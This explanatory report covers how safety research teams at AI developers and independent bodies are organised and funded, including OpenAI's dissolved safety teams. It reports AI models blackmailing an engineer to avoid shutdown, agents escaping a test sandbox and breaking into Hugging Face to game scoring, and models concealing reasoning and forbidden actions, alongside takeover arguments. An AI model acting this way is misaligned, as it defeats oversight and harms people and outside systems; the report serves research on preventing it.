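# Safety research teams at frontier AI companies and independent safety organisations: how they are set up, governed and funded

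## Why AI companies and foundations pay for research on human extinction

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, employ researchers to keep such systems from killing everyone or permanently taking control away from people. Foundations and private donors pay for the same kind of research at charities and universities. Many of the people who started this work, and many who do it now, think AI could end humanity within their lifetimes, though other researchers, some of equal standing, call that science fiction.

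### The argument

People in the field use "existential risk" to mean the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Humanity could not recover from either outcome, as a town can rebuild after a fire. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of control as existential only if people have lost real influence over the large decisions and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. Handing a job to a machine does not meet that definition, but people could lose their future in this sense while remaining numerous and prosperous.

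The argument for this research starts with the kind of AI that companies are trying to build. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian charity, told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that the field is aiming for AI far smarter than all humans and that "we don't know how to do that safely". Developers don't program a system's aims directly. They train it until its behaviour scores well, and a system can score well while pursuing something other than what they intended. When developers notice such a fault in an ordinary product, they can easily switch the model off and retrain it. A system more capable than its developers could anticipate this. A shutdown would probably make it less likely to achieve its aims, so it would have a reason to hide the fault, copy itself elsewhere or otherwise stop people from interfering. If it succeeded,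 nobody could correct the original mistake.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects some of the classic statements of how AI could cause human extinction without malice. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that a machine could use human bodies, and the things people need to survive, for other purposes. Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, thought the more likely danger was a machine that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes people out while pursuing some other goal. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a slower process that requires no rogue machine, in which one part of society after another drifts out of human control and the loss of control in each part reinforces it in the others.

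On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the methods behind modern AI. A forum post from the same day, *Statement on AI Extinction*, noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed, along with executives from Microsoft and Google, but that nobody from Meta's leadership had. The statement gives no probability or date and commits nobody to any action, which helps explain how so many people could sign it.

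Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of racing to build systems they could not control. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed about the danger and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). These statements show what some insiders believe, but they are poor evidence of what AI researchers in general believe, because the people who speak up are mostly the worried ones.

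### What researchers say when asked

The best-known attempt at a broader sample comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has polled authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. Its latest round is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six top venues in 2023. About one in ten replied, and 1,580 answers remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Respondents answered in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026.

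The main question was how likely respondents think it is that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. The question's English wording appears in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the previous round.

People often leave out part of the survey question when they cite the result. Scher described it on television as a 10 percent chance that the technology "kills us all", but the question also covers a future in which people survive without power. The median answer doubled from 5 percent in 2023, while the mean rose by a smaller proportion from 16.2 percent, the 2023 figure given in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Answers also varied widely. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should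 You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents said 1 percent or less and another quarter said 25 percent or more.

The 10 percent figure deserves some weight, though not a great deal. Nine in ten of those invited did not answer, and AI Impacts thinks its sample probably under-represents staff at the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. Answers also depended heavily on wording. Respondents gave 2042 as the year when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked the same about automating every occupation. Their answers about extinction may be just as sensitive to wording. An earlier forecasting tournament, cited in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, produced an estimate of about 3 percent for extinction from AI this century. People who came to a Harvard event on the subject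 gave a median near 50 percent before anyone had spoken.

The difference between a 3 percent and a 10 percent risk may matter less to funders than it seems, because either would justify spending a good deal on research that can lower it. In the AI Impacts survey, 72 percent of respondents wanted more work on AI safety, but they were split almost evenly on whether AI progress should be faster, slower or unchanged.

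### The sceptics

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is the best-known dissenter. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

In Seoul in October 2026, Yann LeCun gave two technical reasons for rejecting the idea that AI will dominate humanity. He said that today's systems understand the physical world badly and, except in mathematics and software, mostly reproduce knowledge that people have already accumulated. He also said that progress comes gradually, across many fields, so no superhuman machine will appear overnight and take charge. He argued that, with proper safety standards, building AI is safer than building jet aircraft. 박 (2026) reported these remarks in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

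The two sides interpret the same events differently. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) got out of a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. LeCun blames the engineers, saying that the agents did what they had been asked to do and that the test environments "were leaky and horribly designed". People who accept the extinction argument see agents breaking into another company to get a better score as a small example of the fault they fear. Both can be right about the July incident, but they disagree about whether better engineering will remain enough as the systems improve.

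LeCun worries more about who will own AI. "Capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", he said in remarks quoted by TVW, because people will get nearly all their information through it. El Destape's *Está delirando* adds that big companies may use talk of catastrophe to shape rules that keep out new competitors. According to TVN24's *Nie zniszczy świata ani rynku pracy". Ekspert uspokaja*, LeCun also tells people not to listen to chief executives on the subject, since they gain from stressing how powerful their products are. LeCun has a stake as well, having founded AMI Labs, which is betting on a different kind of AI.

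Other sceptics object mainly that the debate about extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. The surveys give this view some support. In the AI Impacts poll, 83 percent of researchers saw AI-assisted false information as a substantial or extreme concern, while 46 percent said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main worry.

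*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety. This weakens arguments that rely on their authority, whether those arguments are for or against taking the risk seriously. The sceptics may still be right, and people who know the safety literature well often started reading it because they were already worried.

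### The working vocabulary

| Term | Meaning | Everyday comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far | One of the few firms able to build a large airliner |
| Alignment | Making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking | A babysitter who keeps to the agreed bedtime after the parents leave |
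| Interpretability | Research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings | A mechanic who opens the bonnet instead of relying on a test drive |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | A test of whether a model could help with severe harm, such as building a biological weapon or a large cyberattack | Checking whether a toddler can reach the medicine cabinet |
| Product safety work | Measures that prevent misuse or harm in today's products, as distinct from research on future systems | A child-proof cap |
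| Safety framework | A developer's published policy on which abilities trigger which precautions, and who decides | A school's rule on how much snow closes it, and who makes the call |
| External evaluator | An outside body that tests a developer's models or checks its safety practices | A surveyor who inspects a house before the sale |
| Compute | The computing power used to train, run or study AI models | Oven space in a bakery |
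| Full-time equivalent (FTE) | A count of staff in which two half-time workers make one | Two people sharing one receptionist's job |
| Public benefit corporation | A US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests | A grocer whose charter also commits it to feeding the neighbourhood |

### From charities to companies

Charities were the first to do this research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two backers founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called MIRI, in 2000 to hasten the arrival of superhuman AI. Within a few years Yudkowsky had concluded that such AI might kill everyone, and the institute turned to preventing that. In 2005 Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which ran an early poll of experts. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that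 the respondents saw about a one in three chance of advanced AI turning out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

The early money came largely from people who had made fortunes in technology. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave to several of the charities and in 2014 helped start another, the Future of Life Institute. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the institute in January 2015, and by the summer the institute had awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects.

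In December 2015 Musk, Altman and others announced OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory, with $1 billion in pledges and a promise to work without needing to earn a return. In 2017 it received a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good). Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation, sat on OpenAI's board from that year until 2021.

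DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, had researchers working on technical safety by 2016. That year Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Oxford institute published a paper on how to keep a learning system from learning to resist interruption, a simple case of the correction problem.

Anthropic followed in 2021. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues to start the company. According to Financial Express, Tallinn led its first large funding round that May, which raised $124 million to develop AI systems that people could better understand and control. The founders reasoned that making the strongest models safe requires having such models to study, and that building them costs more than donors will give. The objection is that this adds another competitor to the race to build them. Anthropic's revenue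 in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion.

### Three kinds of body

A safety research team is a group of employees at an AI developer whose main job is technical research on preventing severe harm from AI. It is similar to a carmaker's own crash-test department. The team can study models months before their public release, use the company's compute and change how the next model is trained. However, it may not be allowed to publish its findings, and it can hold back a product only if the company has given it that power. Management can also close the team, as OpenAI has done with more than one such team since 2023.

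An independent research organisation studies AI safety from outside the developers, much as a university laboratory might buy cars and crash them to test their safety. It may be a charity, a company or a university institute. It picks its own questions and can publish results that embarrass a developer, but it lacks inside access to developers. METR and Redwood Research, two such organisations, investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's invitation. Without an invitation, outsiders can study only models that anyone can use or download, and they cannot change how a company trains its own models.

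A grantmaker is a foundation or fund that pays others to do research. The best-known example is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. A grantmaker can get research on a neglected subject started, as the 2015 grants did, and keep unprofitable work going for years. It cannot order a developer to do anything, and its money gives it less influence over a company with billions in revenue than it did over a young non-profit. It can also unintentionally narrow a field, because researchers who depend on a few funders tend to propose what those funders already like.

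## Choosing what a company safety team studies and where it sits

A developer that sets up a safety research team has to decide whether the researchers will work on product safety or on problems that only more capable models will have. It also has to decide whether they will form their own department or sit with the people who train the models. Most large developers do some of each, and the balance shifts when a launch or an incident puts them under pressure.

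### Today's products or future systems

For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked developers to describe their safety teams and to distinguish immediate product safety from forward-looking research. Product safety included training models on human feedback, preventing jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) and building classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers). Forward-looking research included interpretability and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the fault.

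Product safety work is easier to manage. In February 2026 Anthropic gave itself until January 2027 to build a system that could find as many ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters as everyone in its bounty programme, which pays members of the public to find them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic compared the system with the bounties it had run between April and September and met the goal on 6 October. A manager can plan, staff and check a project like that. Product safety work also prevents harm this year, and a filter that stops someone making a pathogen is worth having whatever one thinks about superintelligence.

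Research on future systems rarely has a deadline or a benchmark. The main argument for doing it now is that developers may not have time later. People worry most that a model will become capable enough to hide its aims from those correcting it, and current models may show only faint signs of this. If developers wait until the problem is obvious, they may have only the few months between two product launches to find a remedy, and customers will not pay for the research in advance. But researchers who study systems that do not exist yet can spend years on the wrong problem, because they have no results that would expose the mistake.

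A lot of work does not fit neatly into either category. In 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI models, acting as assistants in a fictional company, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. A member of its alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (reposted by Willison, 2026). Although the test was meant to persuade, it later led Anthropic to a gap in how it trained its models and helped improve the product.

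Whether a project is labelled safety or capabilities research matters more once a company attaches rules to the label. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety work is exempt. The newsletter Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, objected that Anthropic itself decides which projects count as safety work. The objection is fair because a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably could count as either safety or capabilities research.

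### A separate team or researchers among the trainers

A separate team can study one question for years. Its manager is not responsible for the next launch, so anyone who wants to move half the staff onto an urgent bug has to ask for them openly. Its members can also tell the training groups that a model is unsafe without criticising their own manager's product. But such a team is easy to ignore, because its papers change nothing until the people who control training adopt them. A department with its own name and budget is also easy to target in a reorganisation, as happened at OpenAI.

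Safety researchers who sit with the people training a model can see and change what goes into it. They hear about a new training method while it is still an idea and easy to drop. But they share the trainers' deadlines and often their managers, and can easily end up working on whatever the next model needs.

Anthropic tried a variation on this in November 2026. It moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the groups that train and run its models, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and then began moving more than 100 others (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Some were senior team leaders. People who have built a training system have a good idea of where its faults lie, and their former colleagues are likely to listen to them. But the company can also move them back just as quickly, and some of the new work, such as protecting its models from theft,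 addresses present dangers rather than future systems.

Mathur also reported that Anthropic now assesses how major new algorithms affect safety and monitoring before it uses them in training. A safety team can do that only if it sees the training groups' plans early. This is probably the best argument for placing at least some safety researchers in the training groups, even at a company that keeps a separate team for longer-term questions.

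### Who does what in late 2026

Anthropic named four teams in its answer to the Future of Life Institute: alignment science, interpretability, the frontier red team and safeguards. According to Anthropic's research page, the alignment team works to understand the risks of AI models and find ways to make sure future ones behave well. The frontier red team stress-tests models to learn the full range of what they can do now and to anticipate what comes next. Its work includes evaluating models for dangerous capabilities. Safeguards deals mostly with misuse of current products, though it has had its own research group since 2025.

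Another Anthropic team shapes the character of Claude, the company's AI model. According to W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, the philosopher Amanda Askell leads it and is the main author of Claude's "constitution", a document on how Claude should behave and why. Jan Leike joined from OpenAI in May 2024 to lead alignment research and reported at the time to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. In 2025 Logan Graham headed the frontier red team within the policy division, under the co-founder Jack Clark. That placement partly separated the people testing for dangerous abilities from the people training the model, and made it easier for the testers to reach governments.

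Google DeepMind's published survey answers don't list its teams, but in August 2024 its researchers described a single safety and alignment organisation under Anca Dragan. One part, Gemini Safety, handled safety training for the company's current models. Another, which Rohin Shah helped to lead, studied the alignment of future systems and ran dangerous-capability evaluations, with the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg as its executive sponsor. Putting product work and long-term research under one leader lets that person quickly pass findings between them, but also quickly move people from long-term research to product work. How well this design works therefore depends a good deal on who the leader is.

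Meta's safety staff work inside Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds its models, under the company's AI chief, Alexandr Wang. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that one team handles preparedness (testing for severe risks before a release), red teaming and alignment, and another handles AI security. A team that has to test and attack each new model and also study alignment can most easily postpone the alignment research.

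Microsoft has long approached AI safety through company-wide policy, which its Office of Responsible AI sets. Its AI red team, formed in 2018, attacks products to find weaknesses. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a superintelligence team and promised that whatever it built would stay under human control. He made the same team responsible for making AI more capable and keeping it controllable.

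Safe Superintelligence goes furthest in merging the two jobs. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 and runs it. The company says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" (quoted in Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). It has reportedly raised $8 billion. It has no everyday products to maintain, so little could crowd out long-term research. But outsiders cannot tell how much of the $8 billion pays for safety and how much for making the system more capable.

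Among the Chinese developers, Z.ai gave the clearest account. Its Safety Center has a little over ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety by preventing jailbreaks, building classifiers and controlling the live service. The company listed no team for research on future systems, but its written risk rules for employees' use of new models cover scheming, in which a model hides what it is trying to do. Z.ai also told the Future of Life Institute that it has an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control, but has not published it because the field is changing so fast.

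Alibaba Cloud divides the work between the team behind its Qwen models and the company's security team. DeepSeek has published no strategy for existential risk, though it releases partly trained copies of its models, which outside researchers can study. The institute's reviewers wrote that they had no evidence of "a meaningful safety team" at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and the French developer Mistral did not answer the survey, so the institute relied on public material up to early June 2026. These companies may employ safety researchers unknown to outsiders, but such researchers would still be contributing little to the rest of the field.

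### What Anthropic learned from a blackmailing model

Anthropic's own models did badly on the blackmail test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96 percent of trials, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short public account of the follow-up research. The full study, also titled *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), investigated why this happened and which kinds of training would stop it.

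The researchers considered three explanations. Anthropic might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour during safety training, the behaviour might have been a side effect of training Claude in other skills, or the safety training might not have covered the situation. They concluded that the last explanation was largely right. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all its safety examples were conversations with a person, whereas in the test Claude worked alone and used tools such as email. They think that, without relevant training, Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction about AI often goes. One piece of evidence is that Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI another name.

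They then tried remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, a mid-sized model. Their main measure was the average result across three traps, which tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Amounts of training text below are in tokens, the fragments of words that language models process.

| Extra training | Amount of text | How often the model misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
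| None | None | 22% |
| Similar traps, with the AI not taking the bait | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar traps, with the AI also reasoning about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Surprisingly, thousands of examples of an AI behaving well in situations very like the test made only a modest difference (second row). They began to work when the AI in them also explained its choice.

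The advice examples worked about as well with a small fraction of the text, although they looked much less like the test. In each one, a person asks Claude for help with a dilemma, such as whether to reach a reasonable goal by getting around someone's oversight. Claude only gives advice, and has no tools and nothing at stake. The researchers had Claude draft each answer and then rewrite it using the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the model still misbehaved 19 percent of the time, so nearly all the benefit came from the quality of the reasoning.

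A developer that responds to a bad test result by training on the test loses a warning signal and may gain very little safety. In the study, doing this lowered the score but did not reduce misbehaviour on automated audits kept separate from the training. Anthropic had already used this kind of data in two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic trained by the broader methods.

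Broader training material carried over better. Of the models compared in an older version of the audit, the one trained on advice misbehaved least overall. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. None of the stories were written to target the test, and many just described difficult conversations. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards.

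These results are good, but they cover one kind of failure at one company. Kutasov and colleagues don't think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test. Some of the learning also looked shallow. After studying the constitution, a model gave different answers when asked what "Claude" believes and what it believes itself. Anthropic's later paper *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (August 2026) describes AI agents that looked for remedies to ten alignment failures. It also cautions that its tests only roughly approximate real-world misbehaviour.

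Anthropic's staff do not regard the larger problem as solved. Davis took the title of *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved* from a goal in the company's public benefit report, and compared that goal with a remark by Evan Hubinger, one of the study's contributors. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one.

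The study is a reason for a company to place its researchers close to training. People outside Anthropic could have discovered the blackmail, and models from other developers did the same thing. But to find the cause, the researchers had to know what was in the training data and be able to change it. Anthropic then applied the new methods to every Claude model it released from Opus 4.5 onwards. The work also crossed team boundaries, since its contributors included Askell from the character team and Chris Olah, who is best known for interpretability.

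### Why the interpretability team shortened its horizon

Interpretability used to be the standard example of research that needs protection from product deadlines, because nobody expected it to help with the next release. Researchers hoped to explain how every part of a model contributes to what it does, so that people could check its aims directly instead of inferring them from its behaviour.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how hope for mechanistic interpretability rose and faded. Researchers first looked for single artificial neurons that stood for single concepts, and mostly failed to find them. In 2023 they made progress by looking at combinations of neurons, which they labelled using smaller AIs. By 2024 and 2025 it was clear that methods that had worked on simplified models broke down on real ones, and that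 different teams mapping the same model got different results. A combination that seemed to stand for God would also respond to text that was only vaguely religious, or not religious at all. For practical jobs such as detecting lies, the maps generally did no better than simpler techniques.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed course first. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues) announced that the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could tackle directly. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team aims to choose tasks on today's models that stand in for important safety problems and let researchers test whether a method works. One of Nanda's examples was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being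 tested.

Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026 that the team had focused mainly on a long-term effort to understand fully how neural networks work. Over the past year it had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved hard to reach, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text were doing better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

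Disappointment with the old programme was only part of the reason. Developers monitor their models largely by reading what they write, including the reasoning that many models write before answering. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI had reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, researchers will soon need to be able to examine the models' internal workings.

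Recent incidents added to the demand. Claude and other systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic wanted to know what the models were "thinking" at the time, which is a natural question for interpretability researchers. The team also wants to predict how training will change a model, because, in its experience, alignment training "often generalizes poorly". This is reasonably consistent with the blackmail study, in which Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carried over and some did not. Nobody can yet reliably predict which training will carry over.

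The change looks sensible. The old methods had underperformed for years, and a team at a rival company had reached much the same conclusion independently of Anthropic's recent incidents. But *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) presents a serious opposing view, arguing that the field misread its early evidence. Researchers had found almost no neurons they could understand in the last layer of one early image model, and they took this as a sign that networks jumble concepts together arbitrarily. Cammarata blames ordinary design flaws in that model. With later design improvements, and no change in size or training data, at least 99 percent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

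Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks people can now understand most neurons even in very large models, but calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds up, two of the best-equipped teams in the world turned away from explaining whole models at about the time it was becoming feasible. A company can reduce the risk of doing the same by keeping just a few people on that work.

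### When product tasks crowd out research

A safety team is failing in its purpose when product tasks have crowded out research on future systems. Usually nobody decides that this should happen. A launch needs testing, a customer finds a jailbreak, a regulator wants a report, and each request is reasonable. After a year of these requests, the team is busy and useful, but nobody is doing the research it was set up to do.

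Outsiders can use published research as a rough check on what a company's safety team studies. The Future of Life Institute counted companies' papers on technical safety work relevant to extreme risks, extending a list that Zach Stein-Perlman had compiled for the website AI Lab Watch. It left out papers that aimed mainly to make models more capable.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
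|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Meta's drop from five papers to one in 2025 should prompt questions, as should Google DeepMind's slower decline up to that year, though both companies published at a faster rate in early 2026. Counting papers gives minor and major ones equal weight. It also leaves out unpublished work, so a fall may reflect more secrecy rather than less research. A lack of listed papers is easier to interpret when the company has also described its team. For example, Z.ai's Safety Center covers only product safety and has no papers on the list.

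Inside a company, how researchers spend their time is better evidence. A manager can ask how many of them worked last quarter on something that no current product needs, and how many had planned to but were called away. Staff numbers alone are not enough to judge this. Anthropic's transfers in November made its safety effort larger, but any staff who spend the winter securing computers will not be studying how to align a superintelligence during that time.

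The interpretability team's new plan is a borderline case, because monitoring what models leave unsaid is useful today and will matter more as models improve. Lindsey also kept basic research on how models think and generalise as one of the team's aims. That research is the part of the plan most at risk, because every new incident will bring another urgent investigation, which the people doing the research are best placed to carry out.

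## OpenAI's safety teams from 2023 to 2026

Since July 2023 OpenAI has had at least four teams working on the risks of very advanced AI. Three no longer exist, and the company and the Financial Times disagree about whether the fourth does. When OpenAI breaks up such a team, the staff who stay move to other groups, and outsiders struggle to find out whether they continue the work there.

| Team | Task | Leaders | Period | What became of it |
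|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Find out how to control AI much smarter than people | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | July 2023 to May 2024 | Both leaders left, and the work went to other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Advise on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI | Miles Brundage | Until October 2024 | The economists went to the chief economist, the rest to various teams |
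| Mission Alignment | Promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone | Joshua Achiam | September 2024 to February 2026 | Seven staff went to other teams |
| Preparedness | Test models for catastrophic risks and plan precautions | Aleksander Madry, then Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later Dylan Scandinaro | From late 2023 | Disputed |

AGI is short for artificial general intelligence. OpenAI uses the term for highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people.

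### Superalignment

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. It gave the team four years to find a way to control such systems, along with a fifth of the compute it had secured by then. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team with Leike, who put the deadline at mid-2027 in episode 24 of AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research. The deadline was very ambitious, but outsiders could check whether the team met it.

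OpenAI had three safety groups by December 2023, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, Preparedness assessed what the models could do, and Superalignment worked on the safety of AI that would surpass people.

The Superalignment team lasted ten months. Sutskever left in May 2024 and Leike resigned the same week, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Leike also thought the company had put too little compute into learning to control systems smarter than people. OpenAI said it had begun weeks earlier to integrate the team's work more deeply into its research groups, according to *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (Axios, 2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive,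 agreed with Leike that the company had "a lot more to do". Greg Brockman, its president, wrote that OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns.

People kept leaving over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 staff working on AGI safety remained. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "individually giving up". His estimate covers the whole company, not just Superalignment, and he made it after he had left. But Goldman named ten people who had gone, including Sutskever and Leike, so the estimate is plausible.

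Kokotajlo also said that some of the remaining researchers had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, which partly supports OpenAI's account. But the people responsible for the work kept changing. John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment at OpenAI, left for Anthropic that August, three months after Leike.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team did more policy work than technical research. Brundage, its senior adviser, told executives and the board what he thought OpenAI needed to do before it built AGI. He resigned in October 2024 after six years at the company, writing that neither OpenAI, nor any other frontier developer, nor the world was ready for AGI.

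Brundage left on much better terms than Leike. He wanted more independence and freedom to publish, and OpenAI offered to support his later work. He thought a company could reasonably limit what its researchers publish and had helped write OpenAI's rules, but said that for him "the constraints have become too much". In a farewell message published by the newsletter Obsolete, he told colleagues that the economic researchers, until recently part of AGI Readiness, would join Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist. The others would go to various teams, and Brundage was arranging to hand some projects to Achiam's new Mission Alignment team.

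Altman had announced that team a month earlier, on 25 September 2024. Its job was to promote OpenAI's mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quoted a more technical description from the company, which said the team would keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Gizmodo described it as apparently the successor to Superalignment, but that is generous for a team with seven employees.

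OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment in early 2026 and moved its seven members to other teams. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist" and announced in July that he was leaving. Any projects that Mission Alignment had inherited from AGI Readiness had therefore lost their team for the second time in about 16 months, and outsiders have no good way of telling whether another team took them on.

### Preparedness up to early 2026

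Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up Preparedness to check models for catastrophic risks before release. It looked at cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, persuasion, and models acting on their own. OpenAI needed these tests for every major launch, so demand for Preparedness's work was steadier than demand for Superalignment's.

Its leaders still changed often, and three of them each held the job for less than a year. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI moved Madry to another research job in July 2024. Candela took over, but stepped down the following spring to become, in Candela's words, "an intern" on a team working on healthcare. Scandinaro came from Anthropic in February 2026 to lead the safety team, but had stopped leading it by August.

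When Candela stepped down in April 2025, a spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had already divided preparedness work among several teams working on capabilities, evaluations and safety measures. It had also brought safety decisions together under one staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, led by Sandhini Agarwal. More than a year later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up the team.

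### The July 2026 merger

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who already led alignment and became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Zeff first reported the changes in Wired.

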